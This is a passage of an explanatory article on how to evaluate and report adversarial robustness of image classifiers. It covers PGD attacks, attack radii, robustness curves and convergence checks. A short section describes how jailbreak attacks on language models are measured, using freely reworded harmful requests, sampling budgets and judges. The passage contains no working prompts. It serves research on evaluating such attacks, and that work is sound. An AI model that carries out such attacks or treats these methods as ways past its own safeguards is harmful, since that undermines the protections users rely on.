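# Reporting adversarial robustness results: attack radii, hyperparameters and proxy choices

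## What a robustness figure claims and what it depends on

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They usually report it as a percentage with a few qualifiers, such as "58% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255". *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists that figure as the published result for a network that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The test images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack, their own ensemble of four attacks, on the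 network at the same radius and got 53.42%, which differs from the published figure because the two evaluations searched for failures in different ways.

### The terms in the claim

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a model fail. In most image research it is an ordinary picture with small changes, such as a photograph of a truck that still looks like a truck to a person but that the classifier labels "frog". The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. In the 58% example the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the network completely (a "white-box" attacker), and may shift each colour value by at most 8 steps on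 the usual 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range.

The symbol ℓ∞ names a norm, a rule that turns a change spread over thousands of pixel values into a single size. Four norms are common:

- ℓ0 counts how many values changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

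The radius, written ε and also called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the threat model allows, and it has no meaning unless the norm is given. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 stays within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up the field's public leaderboard, uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and only 0.5 for ℓ2 on this dataset. It takes both values from earlier work, which chose them so that an image's true label should not change within the radius.

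Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. Readers need both numbers because a defence can gain robustness but make more errors on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones have substantially lower clean accuracy.

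Papers use different denominators for attack success rate, so it doesn't always equal 100% minus robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, though not all, require the model to have classified the original input correctly. The network of Rice and colleagues has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its attack success rate is 46.6% if every wrong answer counts, and 37.4% if the calculation includes only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

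### The worst-case formula

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, f for the model, δ for the attacker's change and L for a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The quantity of interest is then

E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where E is the average over inputs and labels. The maximum belongs to the most damaging allowed change for one input. If L is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the whole expression equals one minus the true robust accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula the common frame for both sides of the subject. An attacker tries to solve the inner maximum, and a defender trains the model to make the resulting average small.

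The average is easy to estimate from a few thousand test images, but the maximum is hard to find. With whole-number colour values and a radius of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, so a single photograph has on the order of 10^3780 candidate images around it. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Croce and colleagues cite proofs that computing exact robust accuracy within norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Evaluators therefore search for a bad input and hope it is close to the worst one.

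The 0-or-1 loss gives the search no direction to move in, because it stays flat until the label flips. Attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for misclassification. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. A surrogate may not track the true error, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) observes that theorists know much less about when it does in the worst-case setting than in ordinary classification.

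### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name it climbs, because the attacker wants a higher loss. For one image it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting change δ inside the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the input. For each colour value, its sign shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
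3. Move every colour value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: cut back to ε any part of the change that now exceeds it, and keep colour values within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T iterations.
6. Start again from a new random point, for R restarts in all, and count the attack as successful if any point along the way received a wrong label.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Rice and colleagues write the step and the projection onto the radius as simple clipping:

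δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε).

For other norms, PGD scales the step differently and projects the result to the nearest point inside the ball. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step from the original image to the edge of the allowed region. PGD requires one forward and one backward pass through the network per iteration, so 100 iterations with 10 restarts require 1,000 of each per image.

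### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and confirm the wrong label. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the radius, or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as robust in both cases, so on a given test set it is always equal to or higher than the true value.

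Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give a toy case in which a search can miss an adversarial example that exists. The input is a single number, the model has three classes, and the attacker may move the input left or right by up to ε. One wrong class scores higher than the correct class at the far left, while another comes closer to it at the far right but never overtakes it. The loss rises towards both ends, so a search that starts in the right half climbs to the right edge and fails. One random start finds the adversarial example half the time, and two starts find it 75% of the time.

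Real networks show the same effect. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same unchanged CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 and measured 56.1% robust accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a normal test score is an unbiased estimate, whereas a score under attack tends to make the model look safer than it is. Unlike sampling error, this bias does not shrink with a larger test set. It can also badly distort comparisons between defences. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, existing attacks left 75% accuracy for PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, and 47% for a network trained on adversarial examples. When Uesato and colleagues attacked both with a method that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, PixelDefend's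 accuracy fell below 10%. They could say only that the other network's accuracy was below 47%.

Overestimates of this sort were the norm in the literature. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published results for models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. In the one exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its figure.

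A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the label, which researchers call certification. For one RobustBench entry, a proof guarantees 32.24% robust accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true value lies between those figures. But that network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Most models have no useful proof, so their robustness claims depend entirely on the quality of the attack.

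### Three kinds of choice

The norm, the radius and the attacker's knowledge are threat-model choices that define what a robustness figure measures, so no single setting is correct. It is sensible to fix a main setting in advance and then report results across a range, for instance as a curve of robust accuracy against radius. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from the ℓ∞ 8/255 leaderboard and tests them at five ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 2.0 and four ℓ1 radii from 1 to 10. The attacker's knowledge can matter as much as the radius. Against 7-step PGD, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the attacker had only an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the attacker had a version trained without any defence.

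The number of iterations, the step size and the number of restarts set how hard an attack searches, and they are not part of the robustness claim. "58% at radius 8/255" covers every change within the radius, including those that take a very long search to find. Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. An evaluator should therefore raise the effort until the result stops changing. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% robust accuracy with 100 steps and a single start, and 89.3% with 20 restarts. Step size is harder to choose, because a larger step does not always make the attack stronger and the best value differs between models. A common default is a fixed step of ε/10 with cross-entropy as the loss, and Gowal and colleagues found that combination suboptimal on every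 model and dataset they tried. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses a step of ε/10, but it also reports AutoAttack results, a real safeguard, alongside FGSM and PGD with 20 and 100 steps.

Proxies are the stand-ins that an attack or its scoring relies on: the surrogate loss, a substitute model on which the attacker prepares examples, an approximate gradient where the true one is useless, or a judge that decides what counts as success. These choices can't be increased the way a radius or step count can. A loss that works on one network may fail on another, and nobody can tell beforehand which loss will work. So evaluators try several and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

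Croce and Hein ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately on Rice and colleagues' network, and its accuracy was 57.00%, 53.43%, 53.83% and 61.37%. Counting an input as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks gave 53.42%, only 0.01 percentage points below its accuracy under the strongest single attack. For another network they evaluated, combining the attacks lowered accuracy from 29.10% under the strongest single attack to 26.93%, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

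AutoAttack is only a fixed set of proxies. One defence on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluation adds adversarial examples built on the model from which the defence was derived. Another drops from 75.28% to 73.10% when the attack uses an approximate gradient.

The role of a substitute model depends on the robustness claim. If the claim concerns attackers who cannot see the network, the substitute is part of the threat model. For a white-box claim, attacks from a substitute are just another way to look for failures that the direct attack missed.

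Researchers call a set of runs that varies such choices an ablation. In the same papers, they also use the word in an older sense, for removing a defence's components one by one to learn which of them provide the robustness. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes both. Removing components can also expose a faulty attack, because if a model still looks robust after all its defensive components are removed, the attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist. From here on, "ablation" by itself means varying the settings of the evaluation.

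### How language models differ

Much of this framework assumes a labelled image and a ball around it. For language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always leave the attacker's inputs unbounded, since any text might draw out a harmful answer, so there is no natural radius. Each test uses a request the model should refuse, such as one for help building a phishing website, and the attacker may reword it freely. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attack success rate therefore measures the share of requests for which the attacker got what they wanted, not the share of individual attempts that worked.

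Language models also usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If a single response succeeds with probability p, at least one of K responses succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, p = 0.01 and K = 392 give a 98% chance of at least one success. The claim therefore has to include the attempt budget K, much as it has to include the radius for images.

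Finally, there is no label to check the response against, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether it was harmful. This weakens the argument that measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness. In image classification, errors can be checked against the label, so a weak attack can only make the model look more robust than it is. But judges make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues report that many count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. The measured success rate can therefore be higher than the true one, though a weak attack can still make it lower.

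## Reporting results across attack radii

An image classifier's robust accuracy depends on the attack radius, which the evaluator chooses, so a result at 8/255 describes robustness at that radius only. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness against the radius instead of reporting it at a single point. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 robustness papers from three large machine-learning conferences held in 2019 and 2020, and found that twelve gave results for only one radius, five for a few radii, and five for a whole range. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) still runs every attack that takes a radius at its software library's default of 8/255, and its limitations list a sweep over radii as the most informative robustness check it left out.

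### Two ways to produce the curve

For each test input there is a smallest change that makes the model fail. Call its size d, measured in the chosen norm, and set d = 0 if the model already gets the unaltered input wrong. The input survives at radius ε exactly when d is larger than ε, so

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with d > ε) / (number of inputs).

Together, the distances therefore determine the whole curve. Nobody can compute them exactly for a network of useful size, so evaluators estimate them in two ways.

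One method is to run a fixed-radius attack such as PGD at a series of radii. Twelve radii take up to twelve times as much compute as one. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest a binary search on each input, which attacks at the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the attack succeeded and in the upper half if it failed. Finding d to the nearest 1/255 between 0 and 64/255 takes six attacks per input instead of 64. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) produced curves for 16 models this way in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*.

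The search assumes that an input which breaks at one radius also breaks at every larger one. This is true, but an attack with limited compute may find an adversarial example at 5/255 and miss it at 6/255. It is therefore wise to count an example found at 5/255 against the model at every larger radius too, even if the attacks at those radii fail.

The other way is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack, which searches inside a ball for the point that the model misclassifies most confidently. After a success, the attack shrinks the ball towards the smallest adversarial change found so far, and after a failure it expands the ball. It works for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and returns one distance per input. Sorting those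 distances gives the entire curve from a single run, at any resolution.

The measured curve of robust accuracy against attack radius is an upper bound, like robust accuracy at a single radius, and a weak attack makes it too high. *AttackBench* (2024) and its follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), rank gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the smallest known input changes that fool the model, within a fixed number of passes through it.

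A minimum-norm attack also has to divide its computation across radii, while a fixed-radius attack can use all of it at one radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found AutoAttack slightly stronger at the usual ℓ∞ radius than their own ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. A careful evaluator will run a strong fixed-radius attack at the headline radius and a minimum-norm attack for the rest of the curve, and keep the smaller distance for each input.

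### Which radii to include

The grid should start at zero, where the curve gives clean accuracy. It should include the customary radius, for comparison with published results, and several values on either side of it, and continue until accuracy reaches zero. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a reasonable set in units of 1/255 would be 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 64, with larger radii added if the model still classifies some images correctly at 64. To trace AutoAttack's curves, Scionis and colleagues instead used the customary radius and nine percentiles of each model's estimated distances, which fall where that model's accuracy changes.

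Sweeps often stop too soon to show whether the attack still works. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a defended vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, with PGD at five ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 20/255, and accuracy falls from 76.13% to 58.62%. Accuracy might have collapsed at 32/255, or the attack might have stopped working and left it at 50% however large the radius. The second is a real possibility because this attack takes no account of the defence. To its credit, *DRIFT* calls the figures an upper bound and elsewhere reports attacks designed around the defence.

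The largest radii on the axis are for checking the attack rather than claiming robustness, since a large enough change alters what the picture shows. Risse and colleagues suggest using the smallest distance between two images of different classes as a guide to where that begins. Among 10,000 images from each dataset, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, this ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs.

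Strictly, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness becomes unavoidable at half that distance, although they place its start at about the full distance. The image midway between the two closest images from different classes is within reach of both, so any label the model gives it will be wrong for one of them. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 9/255 for the traffic signs, so a radius of 8/255 is well below the limit for CIFAR-10 but close to it for the traffic signs. The customary MNIST radius of 0.3 would be far too large for the traffic signs.

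### Checks that every curve should pass

Attack success should never fall as the radius grows, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If measured success does fall, the search at the larger radius missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

Well-regarded attacks, too, can succeed less often when they have more options. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 radius fixed and capped the change to any single colour value, which can only take options away from the attacker. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one standard ℓ1 attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Shirian and colleagues attribute such rises to the limits of the search and publish the measured values without smoothing them.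 That seems right, because a dip is evidence about the attack and smoothing removes that evidence. An evaluator who carries successes over to larger radii should publish the raw curve as well.

An attack with no limit on the radius should succeed on every input, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a truck with a photograph of a frog. If an unbounded attack fails on some images, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is applying it incorrectly. The one exception is a model that gives the same answer to every input. No attack can make it misclassify images of the class it always predicts, so its accuracy stays at chance at every radius.

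No model can do better than guessing at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Every colour value is within 0.5 of the middle of the scale, so the attacker can turn every test image into the same plain grey square. With ten equally common classes, whatever label the model gives that square is right for 10% of the images. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for ℓ2 on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so any reported median breaking distance above 9 must be wrong.

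These checks catch broken attacks but not mediocre ones. An attack can reach 100% success at radius 0.5 and still miss a third of the adversarial examples at 8/255.

### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same ten images and finds these smallest breaking distances, in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 2, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11
- Model B: 0, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 15, 18, 20, 24

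Counting the distances larger than each radius gives the two curves.

| Radius (× 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 50% |
| 16 | 0% | 30% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% |

The models are equal at radius 4, model A leads by 20 points at radius 8, and model B leads by 50 at radius 12. Reporting any one of these radii alone would be accurate, but an author who picked it after seeing the results could decide which model appears better.

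Model A's distances cluster just above 8, as one might expect if training pushed the model's errors barely past the radius its makers planned to test. Risse and colleagues saw something similar in two real networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a comparable dataset of clothing images. The curve changed slope at about the radius used in training, which they interpreted as a possible sign of overfitting to that radius.

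They also found real curves that cross within the range of radii that papers commonly use. On CIFAR-10 they compared small networks trained in different ways. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 62% accuracy at 1/255, and one trained with a loss derived from robustness proofs kept 57%. At 4/255 the order had reversed, with 32% for the first and 43% for the second, and at 8/255 the figures were 8% and 27%. A third network, trained for robustness in all norms at once, kept 46% at 1/255, well behind the first, but 9% at 8/255, one point ahead of it.

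Some crossings matter less. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, beat plain adversarial training at radius 0.05 and lost to it at 0.15, but 0.15 is about 38/255, where few people would claim robustness on CIFAR-10. Any measured curve is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so two curves can cross because the attack worked less well on one model than on the other. Risse and colleagues, for example, used only PGD for their ℓ∞ curves.

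Adding a few more radii does not remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of radii with no value in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius on the first list and the other is more robust at every radius on the second. Their proof places points on a line at chosen distances from the two decision boundaries. Experiments are needed to find out how often such reversals occur.

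### How far published rankings move

Scionis and colleagues reported the largest such experiment in July 2026. They took 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, mostly from RobustBench, and attacked each on 1,000 images under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. To see how much a leaderboard depends on its radius, they also ran AutoAttack at ten radii and ranked the defences at each one, leaving out ℓ0 because AutoAttack has no version for it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across the ten radii. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two.

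The ImageNet result is less dramatic than it sounds because several of the defences perform similarly. At the customary radius of 4/255, four of the ten had robust accuracies between 51.3% and 53.9% under AutoAttack, and with 1,000 images the sampling error on each figure is about 1.6 points. Using the same images for every model removes part of that noise, but small effects can still change the order of defences this close together. Scionis and colleagues also report only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that cross beyond the customary radius, so most of the ℓ∞ rank changes probably happen at smaller radii, where the ranking moves closer to the order of clean accuracy.

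One CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks kept 62.2% accuracy at the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5. It ranked 14th of 20 at that radius but third over the whole curve of accuracy against radius.

### Putting the curve into one number

"Third over the whole curve" requires a way to score a curve, and the obvious score is the area under it. This area equals the mean distance, because each of N inputs adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to that input's distance d, for a total of (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N. The mean is 79/10 = 7.9 for model A and 116/10 = 11.6 for model B, both in units of 1/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for an attack without a radius limit. The medians here are 9 for model A and 12 for model B.

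Scionis and colleagues call the area AUREC, for "area under the robustness evaluation curve", and build a score on it. For each input they take the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieved. These distances describe an imaginary model as good as the best defence on every single image, and its curve is what they call the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, of a defence f is then

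DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC(frontier),

with both areas running from zero to the radius where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. A DOI of 1 means that no defence in the pool did better on any image.

If the two lists above give the ten images in the same order, the frontier distances are 0, 3, 9, 9, 10, 14, 15, 18, 20 and 24, with a mean of 12.2. Model A's DOI is then 7.9/12.2 = 0.65, and model B's is 11.6/12.2 = 0.95.

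The score depends on the other models in the pool. If someone added a third model that broke at 30 on every image, model B's DOI would fall from 0.95 to 0.39 even though model B had not changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and publish a fixed reference pool. Adding a model changes only the denominator, so with the same attacks and images, the existing defences are always ranked by their mean distances.

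A more serious problem is that the area can hide large differences in accuracy at particular radii. A user who cares about changes of up to 8/255 should prefer model A, or at least not reject it because its mean is 7.9 against the other model's 11.6. Among the real defences, one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together has an ℓ2 DOI of 60.4%, and another, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, has 59.5%. Yet at ℓ2 radius 0.5 the first keeps 58.9% accuracy and the second 70.3%. Their curves cross at a larger radius, so their areas are nearly equal despite an 11-point gap at the radius where most people would look. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise choosing between defences by their robustness at the radii that matter for the intended use.

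The index still depends on a choice of radius, the upper limit of the integral, although they present it as a ranking that needs no reference radius. In the toy example, model A has the larger area if the curves stop at 8 (6.6 against 6.3), but model B does if they stop at 12 (8.5 against 7.9). Integrating to the end of the curve is also a choice, and it gives weight to radii at which the image may no longer show the same thing. Three of model B's ten images, with distances of 18, 20 and 24, account for more than half of its area. Anyone who reports an area should state the upper limit, and preferably set it at the radius beyond which the labels may no longer be correct.

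### The same trouble with average certified radius

Research on certified defences ran into this problem earlier and on a larger scale. There a proof gives each input its own safe radius. The most popular method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that label with probability p, the answer is safe against any ℓ2 change up to

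R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test set, with zero for inputs that the smoothed model gets wrong. As *MACER* (2020) notes, it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using this metric. Their first example is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Noise never changes its answer, so p = 1 and the formula allows an unlimited radius. In practice, an evaluator estimates p cautiously from a finite number of noisy copies, which keeps R finite. But R grows with the number of copies, so a useless classifier can reach any average radius if the evaluator uses enough of them.

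In a task with two equally common classes, Sun and colleagues compare the useless classifier with a model that is right 90% of the time under noise on every input. The useless classifier scores higher with 50 copies per input (0.565 vs. 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 vs. 0.756), and higher with 200 (0.913 vs. 0.909) and with any larger number.

Easy inputs also count for far too much in the average certified radius. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an input that was already safe adds as much to the average as raising the certified radius from 0 to 0.76 on an input the model used to get wrong. Training methods have come to favor easy inputs as a result. *MACER* trains a network to enlarge its certified radii. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 1, it achieved an average of 0.760, compared with 0.534 for simple training with noise. Certified accuracy rose from 6.0% to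 18.6% at radius 2, but fell from 36.5% to 34.6% at radius 0.5 and from 51.5% to 39.5% at radius 0.

Sun and colleagues then built a method that discards hard images during training and achieved the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10. They also looked at ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim only on the average certified radius and did not show an improvement at every radius.

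Only part of this carries over to curves from attacks. The steep formula for R is specific to smoothing, and an attack distance doesn't rise sharply when a model becomes slightly more confident. But the useless classifier also has an infinite mean distance under attack, because no attack succeeds on half of its inputs, and any mean lets a few very robust inputs offset many fragile ones. Sun and colleagues accept that the field made real progress at large radii. For a fixed certification setting, they recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, which amounts to publishing the curve.

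### Results under other norms

A curve in one norm gives little information about robustness in the others. The table shows where six CIFAR-10 networks rank among the 20 that Scionis and colleagues ordered by DOI, with their labels for the networks.

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
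| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

C6, the best network under ℓ∞, keeps 66.7% accuracy at radius 8/255 but only 7.8% at ℓ1 radius 12, where C8 keeps 51.7%. An ℓ1 radius of 12 lets the attacker move 12 colour values from one end of the scale to the other, and training against changes of at most 8/255 per value never exposes a network to changes that large. Rankings agree more closely across norms on ImageNet, where one network is first under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 and third under ℓ∞.

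Theory gives no general rule for converting one curve into another, except for linear classifiers. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Changing the norm changes only the denominator, so it rescales the curve by a constant factor and keeps its shape. But the factor depends on w, and Risse and colleagues show that two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in ℓ2 and never meet in ℓ∞. For networks, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape.

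The norm and radius don't fully describe an attack. Standard ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. When Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each colour value at 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinarily trained networks spread the same budget over more values and kept a median of 97% of their success. Results varied more for networks trained on adversarial examples. Reporting the typical size of the largest single change makes an ℓ1 result easier to interpret.

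### The case for one fixed radius

Croce and colleagues run the RobustBench leaderboards at fixed radii, which makes more than 120 evaluations comparable. The leaderboards also use the threat models that the networks' developers used in training. The researchers cite criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested defences outside the threat models they were built for and used excessively large perturbations. Failure at 16/255 does not contradict a claim of robustness up to 8/255. Fixing the radius before anyone runs an attack also prevents authors from picking the one that suits them.

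Curves also take a lot of computation, which Risse and colleagues list as a limitation even though they want curves to become the standard tool. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image at a single radius. Minimum-norm attacks have weakened this objection since 2020. The ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built cover a whole curve in between 4,000 and 12,000 passes per image, but they contain only gradient-based attacks and so can't be trusted on defences that hide or distort their gradients.

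How much information a paper loses by reporting a single radius seems to depend on the norm. In the ℓ∞ results that Scionis and colleagues publish for CIFAR-10, ranking the 20 defences by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by DOI. No defence differs by more than two places, so readers of the 8/255 leaderboard are not badly misled about which defences are ahead. Under ℓ2, one defence differs by eleven places and another by nine, so a ranking at 0.5 alone is a poor guide to accuracy at other radii.

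## Showing that iterations, step size and restarts were sufficient

At any radius, a PGD attack has converged when more iterations, a different step size or more restarts no longer change the result. Readers can't check this from a single number, so the evaluator has to run the attack at several settings and publish the result for each.

### Five checks, in order

Most of these checks come from the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

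1. Plot attack success against the number of iterations. With a fixed step size, one long run supplies the whole plot, because its first 50 steps are identical to a 50-step attack from the same starting point. The evaluator only has to record the step at which each image first gets a wrong label. The curve should rise and then level off.
2. Double the iterations. If success goes up, double again, and accept a number only when doubling it changes nothing.
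3. Vary step size and iterations together, for instance steps of ε/20, ε/10, ε/4 and ε/2 at 20, 100 and 500 iterations. Small steps need longer runs, so a comparison at 20 iterations alone would favour large ones.
4. Add restarts from random points until new ones break no further images. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found ten or more starting points effective.
5. Plot the loss over the iterations for single images, especially images that survived the attack. It should rise at nearly every step. If it is still climbing at the end, the run was too short, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller step may help. A loss that stays flat from the start usually means that the gradient gives no direction, which more steps won't cure.

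A few hundred images are enough to choose the attack settings, and the evaluator can then run the strongest settings on the full test set. An image counts as broken if the attack succeeds on it at any setting.

No fixed number of iterations is enough for every model. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at radius 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect attacks that use the model's gradients to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues also cite a case in which even gradient descent needed a million iterations.

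### How far the steps can reach

Simple arithmetic is enough to identify some settings as too weak. Under ℓ∞, each PGD step of size α moves a colour value by at most α, so T steps move it by at most T·α. With radius ε, the boundary is ε away from the original value, and the allowed range is 2ε wide. At a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, PGD therefore needs at least four steps to reach the boundary from the original value and at least eight to cross the whole range.

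Ten steps of ε/10 reach the boundary from the centre only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With a random start, where the initial change to each colour value is uniform between −ε and ε, half of the values begin too far from any given side to reach it in ten steps, so the attack may not be able to reach the corner that contains the worst input.

The number of steps T times the step size α should be at least 2ε, so that the attack can cross the whole allowed range. In practice it should be several times that, because the path is rarely straight. In a sweep over radii, ten steps of 2/255 can cross the whole range at radius 8/255 but cannot reach the boundary from the centre at 32/255. An evaluator who keeps those settings for every radius weakens the attack as the radius grows, and the accuracy curve then falls too slowly. Setting the step size as a fraction of ε avoids this.

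### What ten steps missed in 42 encoders

An attack with enough reach can still fail to converge, as *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed. The paper tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other software to use. They covered most of the common designs, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. The researchers left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its features for 100 ImageNet classes, and used the same 994 validation images to test all 42.

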